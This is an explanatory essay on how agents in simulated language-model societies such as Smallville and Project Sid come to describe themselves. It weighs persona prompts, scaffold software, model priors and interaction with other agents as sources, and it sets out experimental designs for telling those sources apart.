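# Self-Descriptions in Simulated Societies of Language-Model Agents

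## Language-model agents and four possible sources of what they say about themselves

A simulated society of language-model agents is a computer program in which many copies of a language model each play one inhabitant of a shared world. The inhabitants move about, talk, keep notes on events and plan what to do next, all in ordinary written language. Park, Morris and colleagues described the best-known early example, Smallville, a town of twenty-five residents, in *Generative Agents* (2023). *Project Sid* (2024), from the developer Altera.AL, placed up to a thousand agents in the game Minecraft. Other researchers have put agents on imitation social networks.

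Such agents write a good deal about themselves. One might say, for instance, that it is the village's farmer. It may have worked this out by living among other agents. It may also be paraphrasing a line that the experimenters gave it beforehand, answering a question that the software sends every few minutes, or writing what this particular model would write in any village.

### What an agent consists of

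A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is; at temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. The model stores nothing between runs. If an agent uses information on Thursday about what happened on Monday, other software has saved a note and added it to Thursday's text.

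Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to continue all kinds of writing. Post-training then makes it a helpful, polite assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model toward the kinds of answers people prefer. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes this assistant as a character that is meant to be stable, with particular values and traits. A model therefore already has tendencies when it enters a simulated village. Its model prior is what it tends to say before anyone gives it a persona or an experience.

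An agent is a language model run in a loop by software that gives it observations, memory and actions. That software, the scaffold, includes the memory store, any separate modules and the standing questions it sends to the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, and *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the complete deployed system. On this definition, a finding about what "the agents" say about themselves applies to the model and scaffold together, and may not hold if either changes. Verbs such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here. Park and colleagues make the same point about their own agents, and say they do not mean to suggest human-like agency.

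The persona prompt is text in which experimenters tell an agent who it is. It can be a short biography, like the paragraph that each Smallville resident started with, or just a temperament, as in the file Cloos and colleagues gave their agents, which described them as curious and easily bored. Memory is stored text, and its form varies. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), the agents carried a running summary from one step to the next. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own notes and chose what to keep.

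Some scaffolds add reflection, a scheduled step in which the model draws general conclusions from an agent's stored memories. Given ten notes about hoeing and watering, the model might write "I care about farming", which is then added to the memories. No one in the village had said this, and the model wrote it because the scaffold prompted it to generalize.

### Self-descriptions, self-conceptions, roles and reputation

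A self-description is text in which an agent states its own traits, values, role or history. "I am the village's farmer", typed once into a chat, qualifies even if the agent never farms. It becomes a self-conception only if it lasts, the agent uses it, and it guides what the agent does. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports a case that comes close. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a model of itself into its memory and then, as an experiment, predicted that it would open a later cycle by messaging the human operator. Instead, it opened that cycle by rereading the self-model. The self-model had lasted and the agent consulted it, but this doesn't show that it guided what the agent did.

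A role is a lasting pattern of goals and actions that distinguishes one agent from others in its group, whether or not the agent ever mentions it. In *OpenLife* (2026), a study of long-running agents that share a Discord chat, one agent addressed the others most often, and an observer could see this in the message log without asking the agent.

An agent shows reputational concern when it acts to change or protect how others regard it. A farmer agent would show this if it learned that its neighbors thought it stingy and gave away bread to change their minds. The chef agent in Project Sid gave food to those who seemed to value the chef, but this only shows an agent reacting to how others regard it.

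The idea that the self is formed through others comes from the American thinkers Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead. In *The Looking-Glass Self*, Cooley (1902) described a social self made up of ideas drawn from communication. He gave it three elements: imagining how one appears to another person, imagining that person's judgment, and feeling, for example, pride or mortification as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* credits Mead with an original theory of how the self develops through communication.

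### Four sources of one sentence

Suppose an agent in a simulated village writes "I am the village's farmer." This description may come from the persona prompt, where the experimenters either stated the role or implied it with a line about rising early and loving plants. This source is the easiest to check, because anyone with the full prompt can read it.

The scaffold is harder to rule out as a source. If a module prompts each agent every hour to state its job in the community, the agent will name a job whether or not it does any work. General instructions matter too. Szeider ran 18 agents with no task and no peers, and seven of them mainly investigated their own nature. But the system prompt had described every agent as autonomous, existing in cycles and free to do what it wanted, so some musing about existence is not very surprising.

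The same 18 runs also show the effect of the model prior, because Szeider gave six models the same system prompt and ran each three times. In all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1, the agent turned to philosophy about its own nature. In all three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3, the agent set itself projects and carried them out; one o3 agent spent its ten cycles designing a search algorithm modeled on ant colonies. The shared prompt can't explain this difference, although settings such as temperature and maximum response length also varied between models. Priors can affect much smaller choices too. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) notes that model families can prefer different labels before they have seen any social history, and corrects for this when deciding which agents to pair. A model could prefer "farmer" in the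 same way.

The last possible source is interaction with other agents. Neighbors may ask the agent for wheat, thank it, and introduce it to a newcomer as "our farmer", until the phrase enters its memory and then its own messages. The agent may also call itself a farmer because another agent has already claimed the mine.

In practice, the four sources interact. A neighboring agent's words reach the model only through text that the scaffold passes on, and a model that post-training has made agreeable may accept a label that a more contrary model would refuse. It therefore helps to ask which source, if changed, would have changed the agent's self-description, and experiments can test this.

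### Copies of one model diverge without any company

When agents begin alike and end up different, the cause may be their interaction with other agents or it may be chance, and observation alone can't rule out chance. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) describes earlier studies of emergent individuality as observational, with the mechanism left implicit.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times each on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks and recorded the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For one model at its default temperature of 1.0, the median position was token 5. At temperature zero, which should make runs identical, the median was still only token 56, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests introduce small differences. The runs then diverge further because every later token depends on all the text before it. In one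 pair of temperature-zero runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens, then proposed to "search for" a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source in the second. The first run looked in a single file and patched the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

The effects of a chance event in a coding task end with the task, but an agent with memory can carry them forward. Cloos and colleagues put thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 and starting from the same files, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island for thirty hours. Every hour the software reset the island and the conversation but kept the agent's notes. Eight agents climbed the tallest peak. Agent 9 staged a game of bowling and tested how jumping affects a thrown block. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its time laying out pictures in blocks,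 including a butterfly and a sailboat. It was also the only agent that never recorded how to combine a jump with a move. Missing that discovery early, and so not having it in its notes every hour afterwards, may explain most of the difference in its behavior.

The thirteen agents did not share an island, so they were not a community. If they had shared one, an observer could easily have called agent 12 the community's artist and explained how the community had made room for one.

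Interaction can also make agents more alike. In OpenLife, agents became easier to tell apart over several weeks by what they wrote unprompted, but they stayed almost indistinguishable in conversation because they had settled into a shared way of talking. The measure tracked each agent's concerns and behavior, which the paper avoids calling a stable personality. Still, the result means that the size of the difference between agents doesn't show whether interaction affected them.

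### Five ways to separate the sources

If agents start out identical, the persona prompt can't cause differences between them. Takata and colleagues started with ten copies of Llama 2 that had no personality or memories. But making agents completely identical is hard. Each copy had a number for a name and a position on a grid, and one of the ten came out as a different type on a personality test before the simulation began. Chance can also cause differences between agents that start out identical.

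Removing a component, which researchers call ablation, shows whether a result depends on it. Without their social modules, for example, Project Sid's agents lost track of how others felt about them. Cloos and colleagues deleted individual memory entries instead. Deleting the note on a technique hurt performance on the task that needed that technique, and deleting a false belief improved performance. Narrow deletions are easier to interpret than the removal of a whole component, because an agent with no memory at all will fail at so many things that we can learn little from its failure to call itself a farmer.

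In a transplant, researchers give one agent (the recipient) the persona prompt or memories of another (the donor) and measure which of the two the recipient then resembles. Alisch and colleagues found that either kind of transplant moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor. But the donor wrote its memories under its own persona prompt, so a memory transplant also brings over some of the persona.

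Running the same world repeatedly shows which results are accidents of a single run. Alisch and colleagues ran one fifty-agent world ten times from the same starting point. If an agent calls itself a farmer in only one run, there is little to explain. If the same agent does so in nine, something in the starting conditions leads it to do so, though interaction may still play a part, since the same neighbors may push the agent the same way each time.

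Finally, experimenters can run an agent without partners for just as long, with as many model calls and as much of its own text to reread. Of the five tests, this one bears most directly on interaction. In an invented example, twenty agents have the same model, the same scaffold, empty memories and a prompt that mentions no occupation. Ten share a village, and the other ten each get a village to themselves. After an equal number of model calls, the software asks every agent its occupation, and the experimenters count how many different occupations each set of ten names.

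| Occupations named by the ten with partners | Occupations named by the ten alone | What the (invented) result would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | Chance and memory produce this much variety without partners |
| 7 | 1 | The variety depends on having partners |
| 7 | 5 | Most of the variety arises without partners, and the gap of 2 may be chance |
| 1 | 1 | The model prior or the scaffold supplies the answer |
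| 2 | 7 | Partners make the agents more alike |

If all twenty say "farmer", two possible sources remain, and the experimenters could separate them by running a different model in the same scaffold or by rewording the question. A result of seven occupations in each group is the most likely to mislead, because partners might determine who takes which occupation without changing the number of occupations. Suppose that in the shared village no occupation has more than two holders, while among the solitary agents four are smiths and the other six name one occupation each. Both groups name seven occupations, but only the villagers look as if they have divided up the work.

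One village is also only one observation, however many agents live in it, because its residents share a history. If one early conversation had gone differently, all ten answers might have changed. The experimenters would need to run several villages before they could trust any row of the table.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran something close to this design. Groups of eight clones of a Qwen model discussed a budget over 30 rounds. Other clones, with the same briefing notes, used as many model calls to reason alone, and a third set did neither. Each clone answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after, and the researchers added up how far its five trait scores had moved. In one budget scenario, this total averaged 1.68 points for clones with partners, 1.45 for those reasoning alone and 0.76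 for the third set. In a second scenario, the figures were 1.63, 1.43 and 0.71.

Having partners seems to add about 0.9 points compared with the idle clones. Compared with the solitary ones, it adds 0.23 and 0.20. Each scenario had only eight runs with partners and five without, so chance could easily produce gaps of that size (p = 0.14 and 0.39), and the comparison could also miss a modest real effect. The closest match among the invented results is 7 and 5.

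### Two senses of "emergent"

Researchers often call the roles and self-descriptions of such agents emergent, a word that can make two different claims. In the weak sense, a result is emergent if nobody wrote it in any prompt. Park and colleagues use the weak sense when they call Smallville's social behaviors "emergent rather than pre-programmed". In the strong sense, a result is emergent if it would not have occurred without interaction between the agents. Researchers can check the weak claim by reading every prompt, including those buried in the scaffold, but to check the strong claim they need to compare the results with those from agents that had no partners.

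Either sense can apply without the other. Agent 12's butterflies were emergent in the weak sense, because no file instructed it to draw any, but not in the strong sense, because it lived alone. Conversely, a prompt could instruct each agent to take up whatever trade its neighbors lack and to call itself by that trade. An agent that became the village baker this way would be a baker because of its neighbors, so its job would be emergent only in the strong sense, since the experimenters wrote the rule that produced it.

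The title of Takata and colleagues' study makes the strong claim, that individuality emerges through social interactions. The fact that the agents started out identical can't establish this. The case for it depends on a comparison with another version they ran, in which the agents exchanged no messages.

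## How the Smallville agents' self-descriptions were written

The twenty-five residents of Smallville started with personalities and memories, unlike the agents in Takata and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each resident, giving an occupation and relationships with other residents, and ran all the agents on gpt3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. They published the design in enough detail for readers to trace much of what the agents said about themselves back through the software.

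### A paragraph becomes a set of memories

John Lin's paragraph has ten phrases separated by semicolons. The first gives his job, shopkeeper at the Willow Market and Pharmacy, and adds that he loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. The other nine cover his family, neighbors and friends, including his opinion that Sam Moore is a kind man. At the start of the simulation, the software enters each phrase into John's memory as a separate item.

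Each resident also has a name, an age and a few innate traits. *On the Decision-Making Abilities in Role-Playing using Large Language Models* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the starting text for another resident, Hailey Johnson. She is thirty, and her innate traits are imaginative, energetic and resourceful. A second part, the "learned tendency", describes her as a writer who is always looking for new ways to tell stories, and a third gives her current work, a novel about artists who live together.

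Some residents also started with an intention or a feeling. Isabella Rodriguez, who runs Hobbs Cafe, intended to hold a Valentine's Day party, and Maria Lopez had a crush on Klaus Mueller. Users could add others during a run by speaking to an agent as its "inner voice". When a user, speaking as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

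Everything that happens to an agent afterwards goes into the same list, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream. Each item is an English sentence with the time it was created and the time the software last used it. Most are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". Park and colleagues expected the starting paragraph to have less influence as these records accumulated, so that an agent's summary of itself and its behavior would evolve. Whether that happens depends on which memories the software selects.

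### Which memories reach the model

The whole memory stream was too long for the model to read at once. For each situation, therefore, the software scores every memory against a query and passes on the highest-scoring ones that fit. The score has three parts:

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the model assigns when the memory is created. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8.
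- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the query. The software converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The software rescales each of the three parts so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds them with equal weight. Without rescaling, old and new memories would differ little in recency, because a memory the agent has not accessed for two days still has a raw recency of 0.79. Rescaling widens the range so that recency can count for as much as importance or relevance.

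Suppose the software runs the query "Isabella Rodriguez's core characteristics" over four memories, and there is room for only two. The memories and numbers are invented. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the rescaled one.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isabella owns Hobbs Cafe and loves to make people feel welcome | 20 | 0.905 → 0.00 | 5 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.00 |
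| Isabella talked with Ayesha Khan about a Shakespeare reading | 8 | 0.961 → 0.59 | 4 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.84 |
| Isabella moved the tables so that regulars could relax | 12 | 0.942 → 0.39 | 4 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.64 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 0 | 1.000 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The model receives the first two memories and describes Isabella as a welcoming cafe owner with an interest in Shakespeare. The memory about the tables is just as important and relevant, but it was left out because it is four hours older and so scored 0.20 lower.

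Suppose the software runs the same query ten hours later, and nothing has happened in between. The first retrieval reset the age of the two memories it used to zero. The Shakespeare memory now counts as ten hours old, while the memory about the tables counts as twenty-two hours old, the oldest of the four. The scores become 2.25 and 1.25, and the gap grows from 0.20 to 1.00. If the software had measured age from creation, the gap would have stayed at 0.20, because ten more hours shrink every raw recency by the same proportion and the rescaling cancels that out.

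With hundreds of memories instead of four, the jump would be smaller. New memories can also displace old ones because they start fresh, and other queries refresh other memories. But between two memories of similar age, importance and relevance, the one that went into the last self-summary is more likely to go into the next. The documentation of LangChain, a software library with its own version of this design, notes in general terms that frequently used items stay "fresh".

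The lines from the starting paragraph probably have a second advantage because, as general statements about a person, they should be closer in meaning to a query about core characteristics than a note that Isabella set out the pastries would be. An agent could collect a thousand such notes and still base its self-description mainly on what the experimenters wrote.

### Reflection turns events into traits

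Park and colleagues added reflection because agents with only raw observations generalized badly. A user asked Klaus, a sociology student, which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with. Using only observations, Klaus picked Wolfgang, his dorm neighbor, whom he met most often but only in passing. With reflection, the software had also stored the conclusions that Klaus was passionate about research and that Maria shared this interest, and he picked Maria.

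The software starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of an agent's latest events add up to more than 150. That would take about 75 events as important as cleaning a room, or 19 as important as asking someone out. In practice, agents reflected two or three times a day. The software gives the model the agent's 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that could be answered from them. The software then uses these questions to retrieve more memories, and prompts the model to infer five insights and cite the memories behind each one. One insight was "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification", with four memories as evidence. The insights go into the memory stream, where later rounds can build on them.

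One question the model generated was what topic Klaus was passionate about. Any direct answer must attribute a passion to him, even if the records show only that he is a student with a paper to finish. The model also wrote these conclusions in the third person. Klaus says "I" only when he talks to other agents or an interviewer.

Reflection can also turn an instruction into what looks like something the agent discovered about itself. In the lecture *Architecting Generative Agents*, Park (2024) gives an example in which Isabella's memories of planning the party, ordering decorations and looking for ideas lead to the reflection "I enjoy organizing events and making people feel welcome". Nobody wrote that sentence for her, but she was organizing an event because Park and colleagues had given her the intention, so the trait comes indirectly from them.

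### The summary that the software keeps for each agent

An appendix on optimizing the architecture describes the most direct source of self-descriptions in Smallville. Many of the prompts need a short account of who the agent is, so the software writes one at regular intervals and stores it instead of writing a new one each time.

The software writes an agent's self-description by querying the agent's memory for three things: its "core characteristics", its present occupation, and how it feels about its recent progress. The model summarizes the memories that each query retrieves. In the published example, the software prompted it with "How would one describe Eddy Lin's core characteristics given the following statements?" and a list that included his music studies and his new composition. The model described him as a music student who loves to explore different styles and is always looking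 for ways to expand his knowledge. The software then combines the three summaries with the agent's name, age and innate traits, which for Eddy were friendly, outgoing and hospitable.

Every resident's self-description covers core characteristics, occupation and feelings about how life is going because the software requests all three. An output from LangChain's version shows which parts depend on memory. Its example agent, Tommie, had no memories yet. His summary gave his name, his age of 25 and his traits ("anxious, likes design, talkative"), followed by a note that the statements provided no information about his core characteristics.

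The summary goes into a large share of the later prompts. The model uses it to draft the agent's plan for the day, decide whether to react to something, write a line of dialogue or pick a place to walk to. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) analyzes nearly every part of the architecture as a form of summarizing, and calls the summary a critical clue for planning and reacting.

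This creates a second loop, in addition to the one in retrieval. Eddy's summary mentioned his composition and his wish to spend more hours on it. From this, the model wrote a plan in which he composed from one to five in the afternoon, and the software stored the plan in his memory, where the model could use it in the next summary. Later his father saw him out walking and asked how the composition was coming along, and Eddy answered that the walks gave him inspiration. The model wrote the father's question from a prompt that already included the fact that Eddy was working on a composition for class, and it wrote Eddy's answer from a prompt that included his self-summary. Someone watching the town would see a young musician whose family recognizes him as one.

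The Smallville summary comes close to being a self-conception, much closer than a passing remark in a chat, because it lasts and influences what the agent does. But it does so because the software stores the text and adds it to the model's prompt each time, and the agent can't leave it out.

How the software selects memories also affects what an agent says about itself, even when its experiences stay the same. Park and colleagues tried two ways of generating Isabella's answer to the question "What are you passionate about these days?" When the model worked from a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborating on events and projects and about keeping a cafe clean and organized. When the software retrieved only relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and about events such as the Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues preferred the second answer because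 it was more specific and informative, which is reasonable for a game character, but neither answer is a truer account of Isabella's passions.

### What the interview study measured

To evaluate the design, Park and colleagues let the town run for two game days and then interviewed the agents. The interview had 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. The self-knowledge questions asked the agent to introduce itself, describe a typical weekday, and name its occupation, its interests and the people it lived with.

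Five versions of each agent answered the questions. One had the full architecture, and three lacked access to some or all of the agent's memory. The fifth was a crowdworker who watched a replay of the agent's life, read its memory stream and answered in its voice. One hundred evaluators each watched the replay of one agent and had access to its memories. For one randomly chosen question per category, they ranked the five versions' answers from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, which extends the Elo system from chess to contests with more than two players. Two versions with equal ratings should each rank above the other about half the time.

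| Version | TrueSkill rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No memory of any kind | 21.21 |

Every difference between two versions was statistically significant (p < 0.001) except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents with no memory. Removing reflection lowered the rating by 3.01, also removing plans lowered it by another 1.24, and also removing observations lowered it by another 4.43. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers are a weak human baseline. Four of the twenty-five wrote such poor answers about their weekday schedule that other workers had to redo the full set.

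The ratings measure believability, and an agent can be believable by repeating its persona prompt. Abigail Chen, an animator, introduced herself as "always looking for new ways to combine art and technology". Park and colleagues rightly cite this as a consistent and believable answer. But its wording is nearly the same as in the starting texts for John Lin and Hailey Johnson, who are "always looking for" ways to do their own jobs better, so Abigail was very likely paraphrasing a line the experimenters had written about her.

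The ratings pool all five categories, so the study can't isolate how much each component contributed to self-descriptions. Reflection might have greatly improved answers about what to buy a friend for her birthday without improving answers to "What's your occupation?"

The weaker versions also answered from memories that the full architecture had gathered. Park and colleagues chose this because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare, and they argue that it makes their estimates conservative. The version without reflection couldn't read the agent's reflections, but it could read records of plans and conversations that those reflections had influenced. The study therefore measures what reflection adds when an agent answers a question. It doesn't show how an agent would come to describe itself after two days without reflection, or after two days without neighbors,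 since none of the five versions removed the other residents.

The interviews also had flaws. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) re-ran the town with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. The original interview method retrieved a limited set of memories and summarized them before the model answered. They found that this often left out critical information and produced inaccuracies, so they instead gave the model up to 1,000 memories in their original wording. Park and colleagues had already noticed that the agents embellished. When asked about her neighbor Adam Smith, Yuriko Yamamoto said he had written *Wealth of Nations*. No one in Smallville had told her this, and it came from the model's training.

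### Isabella and English literature

The best evidence that other agents changed a Smallville agent's self-description is a short passage in the paper's discussion of errors. While Isabella was planning her party, other residents gave her many suggestions, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These didn't match her interests and characteristics, but she rarely said no. Park and colleagues write that the interests of others shaped her own over time. When someone asked whether she liked English literature, she replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" and added that she had been exploring ways to promote creativity and innovation in her community.

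Park and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. They suspect it made the agents too polite and too cooperative in general. Mei Lin, for instance, often greeted her own husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him as always.

This explanation is compatible with interaction having shaped Isabella's new interest. If her neighbors had talked about football, she would have had no conversations about Shakespeare to draw on. The most natural reading is that the topic came from her neighbors and the enthusiasm from post-training. Her interest would then have depended on interaction, but only because the model agrees with almost everything.

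Isabella was asked whether she liked English literature, and a very agreeable model might say yes even without the party or the neighbors. Retrieval would help too, because a query about literature brings up whatever memories mention Shakespeare. Park and colleagues report no interview with her from before the planning began, and no question about a subject that nobody had raised with her. Either would have been easy to add. If she had also declared a strong interest in beekeeping, for example, the neighbors' influence would not be needed to explain her answer. An open question about her interests would have been better still, because it would not suggest an answer.

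The published interview with Klaus allows a rough version of that comparison. Asked about his interests, he named writing and research and mentioned his paper on gentrification. His introduction and his answer about his occupation kept to the same subject. But when the interviewer asked what inspired him most right now, he listed local politics, medication development, mathematical patterns in nature, Abigail's art project and Jennifer Moore's passion for art. He explicitly credited two of these to other residents, and medication is the business of John Lin's pharmacy. Other agents' concerns therefore turn up in answers to an open question, which counts against the idea that leading questions explain everything. But they turned up in only one of these answers, and Klaus's account of who he was did not change. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), a later project, put similar questions to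 Klaus, and in its published interview he again expressed a fascination with mathematics and nature, alongside his sociology paper.

It's also unclear how deep the agreement went. Of the twelve residents who heard about the party, seven stayed away. When Park and colleagues interviewed those seven, three mentioned conflicts (Rajiv Patel, for example, was busy with an upcoming show), while the other four expressed interest in the party but had made no plan to go. These four could say yes without giving anything up, and saying it didn't guide what they did. Isabella's interest in literature may have been similar. It was part of her self-description, but Park and colleagues describe nothing that she did because of it, so there is no sign that it became part of her self-conception.

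Quick agreement appears in other work with the same characters. *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation* (2024) includes a sample dialogue between Arthur Burton and Ryan Park in which one of them calls job opportunities for young people "something I'm also passionate about". This happened in a single conversation, which suggests that agents can take up a new passion without days of gradual influence.

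Isabella's persona may also have contributed. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT write fuller profiles in the Smallville format, and Isabella's stresses her friendliness, hospitality and wish to make people feel comfortable. This is only indirect evidence of the original wording, but rarely turning down a suggestion is arguably in character for a hospitable cafe owner. Researchers could test this by changing the paragraph that describes her, or with a memory transplant. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024) makes Isabella a "meticulous German" server in the same cafe who always stops customers from smoking and making noise. If that Isabella also took up literature after a few suggestions, the friendly persona could hardly be the cause.

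### How later towns build the self-summary

Choi and colleagues kept most of the 2023 design. Each evening, their software prompted the model to rewrite the agent's status for the next day from its old status, its thoughts and emotions, and its notes on plans. In half of their runs, the agents first read a newspaper article about swine flu. In those runs, the researchers also instructed the model to consider how the news might affect the character's social interactions, and wrote in the prompt that the news reminded the character of a few neighbors who had seemed unwell.

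At the end of the following day, the agents rated themselves on statements such as "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases". On a seven-point scale, agents who had read the article averaged 6.26 for disease avoidance, compared with 3.48 for the others. The two groups' concern about being excluded by friends barely differed, at 4.06 and 4.04. The experimenters had introduced the difference in disease avoidance the night before with a page of text, though conversations during the agents' day in town may have added to it.

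The three runs without the flu article also make it possible to compare attendance across runs, which the original single run did not. Eight, six and eight guests came to Isabella's party, and the same five residents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came every time. If guests had turned up at random, fewer than one resident on average would have attended all three. Something in the starting conditions made these five likely to come. The effect may have come through interactions between agents, since the paragraphs also determine who knows whom and who is likely to pass on an invitation.

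More recent designs set stricter rules for what an agent may conclude about itself. In *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of urban life, the model reflects once at the end of each day and fills in a fixed form with a behavioral tendency, the context in which it applies, the evidence for it and what it implies for future behavior. The software merges a new tendency with an existing one if the two are consistent, adds at most three new ones a day and doesn't store those with little evidence as separate entries. A single remark about loving literature might therefore not be added. The software retrieves the five most relevant tendencies for later prompts. But a stored tendency gains evidence every time the agent acts on it, and the agent acts on it partly because the software keeps retrieving it.

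*ID-RAG* keeps an agent's identity in a separate store, a graph of linked facts that the software consults directly. In simulations of a mayoral election, agents with this store recalled their identity better than ordinary agents by the fourth time step, with every model the researchers tried. The store is meant to keep a persona coherent over long runs, so by that standard Isabella's new interest would be a fault to correct. MicroVerse, another simulated world, instead lets agents edit their own profiles.

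## Experiments in which identical agents take on different roles and personalities

The residents of Smallville differed from the start because Park and colleagues had written a different paragraph about each of them. Other researchers have started every agent with the same text and watched for differences to develop. If some agents then become farmers and others guards, the shared text could explain why the village has those roles, but not why a particular agent took one of them.

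### The software behind Project Sid's villagers

The Minecraft agents in *Project Sid* run on an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). It has ten modules, including ones for memory, goals, social awareness, talking and carrying out skills. The modules run at the same time but at different speeds, so an agent can react to a threat while a slower module is still planning. They all read from and write to a shared record called the Agent State.

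Modules that run separately can contradict one another. In Altera's example, Bob asks another agent, Abby, for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module answers "Sure thing!" while the module that selects her actions sends her exploring, and Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he never received. To prevent this, PIANO has a single module, the Cognitive Controller, that makes high-level decisions and broadcasts them to the others. It receives a condensed selection of the Agent State, and the developers control what that includes. They point out that they could make agents highly sociable by always including the social module's output. The scaffold's settings therefore partly determine how much an agent's neighbors affect its decisions.

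The social module lets agents form profiles of one another's goals and intentions. Altera also used it in tests of how well agents judge others' feelings, but it mattered in the role experiment because agents used the profiles when choosing their next goals.

### Thirty villagers with the same traits

For the role experiment, Altera placed thirty agents in one village for 20 minutes. Every agent had the same two traits. It was independent and preferred to work solo, and it was expressive and let others know what it was doing. The agents also shared the community goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Altera put the same locations into every agent's memory: the town hall, some farmland, a pasture with sheep and pigs, an oak forest, and a cave with coal, iron and diamonds.

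Every five to ten seconds, the software prompted the model for a subgoal that would serve the community goal, which amounts to 120 to 240 subgoals per agent over 20 minutes. After the run, OpenAI's GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals in rolling sets of five and assigned a role to each set. The agents themselves were not asked what their jobs were. GPT-4o labeled one agent a farmer based on five near-copies of "Focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village." Another agent's set had one subgoal about breeding animals followed by four about gathering wood, stone and iron, and GPT-4o labeled that agent as changing from farmer to gatherer.

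Agents with the social module became farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths and largely kept these roles, while the roles of agents without it resembled one another and kept changing. Altera ran each version three times. Neighboring sets of five subgoals overlap, which makes roles look somewhat steadier than the subgoals themselves, but this applies to both versions and so can't explain the difference between them.

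Altera also recorded what the agents did in the game. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and fishers crafted fishing rods and boats. This match between role and action is partly to be expected, because the software shows each agent its social goal when the agent forms an intention, and then translates the intention into game actions. The chart of these actions adjusts the counts within each role and across roles to keep rare actions visible, so a few boats can look as characteristic of fishers as hundreds of seeds do of farmers.

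### How role entropy measures variety

To compare villages, *Project Sid* uses the entropy of the roles, a measure of how hard it is to guess the role of an agent picked at random. If a fraction p of the agents has a given role, that role contributes −p × log₂ p, and the entropy is the sum over all the roles:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When all thirty agents are farmers, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits, meaning each agent's role is certain. With six roles of five agents each, every p is 1/6, each role contributes about 0.431 bits, and the total is about 2.58 bits. The table lists these and other invented villages.

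| Roles of the thirty agents | Entropy in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 30 farmers | 0 |
| 15 farmers and 15 miners | 1 |
| 15 farmers and 3 agents in each of five other roles | 2.16 |
| 5 agents in each of six roles | 2.58 |
| 30 different roles | 4.91 |

The third and fourth villages have the same six roles, but the third scores lower because farmers are especially common there, which makes an agent's role easier to guess. Entropy doesn't measure who holds which role. If all the agents in the fourth village swapped jobs every minute, it would still score 2.58 bits, so a high value doesn't show that anyone has specialized. Altera relies on its separate record of each agent's role over time to show specialization.

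Entropy also depends on how finely GPT-4o divides the roles. One published example of an "engineer" has five identical subgoals about advanced farming techniques, and Altera acknowledges that this agent could equally count as a farmer. In a village of thirty agents who all farm, labeling half of them engineers would raise the entropy from 0 to 1 bit without any change in what they do, so small differences in entropy call for caution. Labeling probably doesn't account for the whole gap between the two versions, because the recorded actions also differ from role to role.

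### What the goal prompt contributed

The appendix of *Project Sid* contains the prompt that generated the subgoals. It includes the agent's name, the community goal, the two traits, a summary of what other people are doing and the agent's current subgoal. The model must decide whether to change the subgoal, under the instruction "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished." The prompt also forbids the agent from building or choosing to be a builder.

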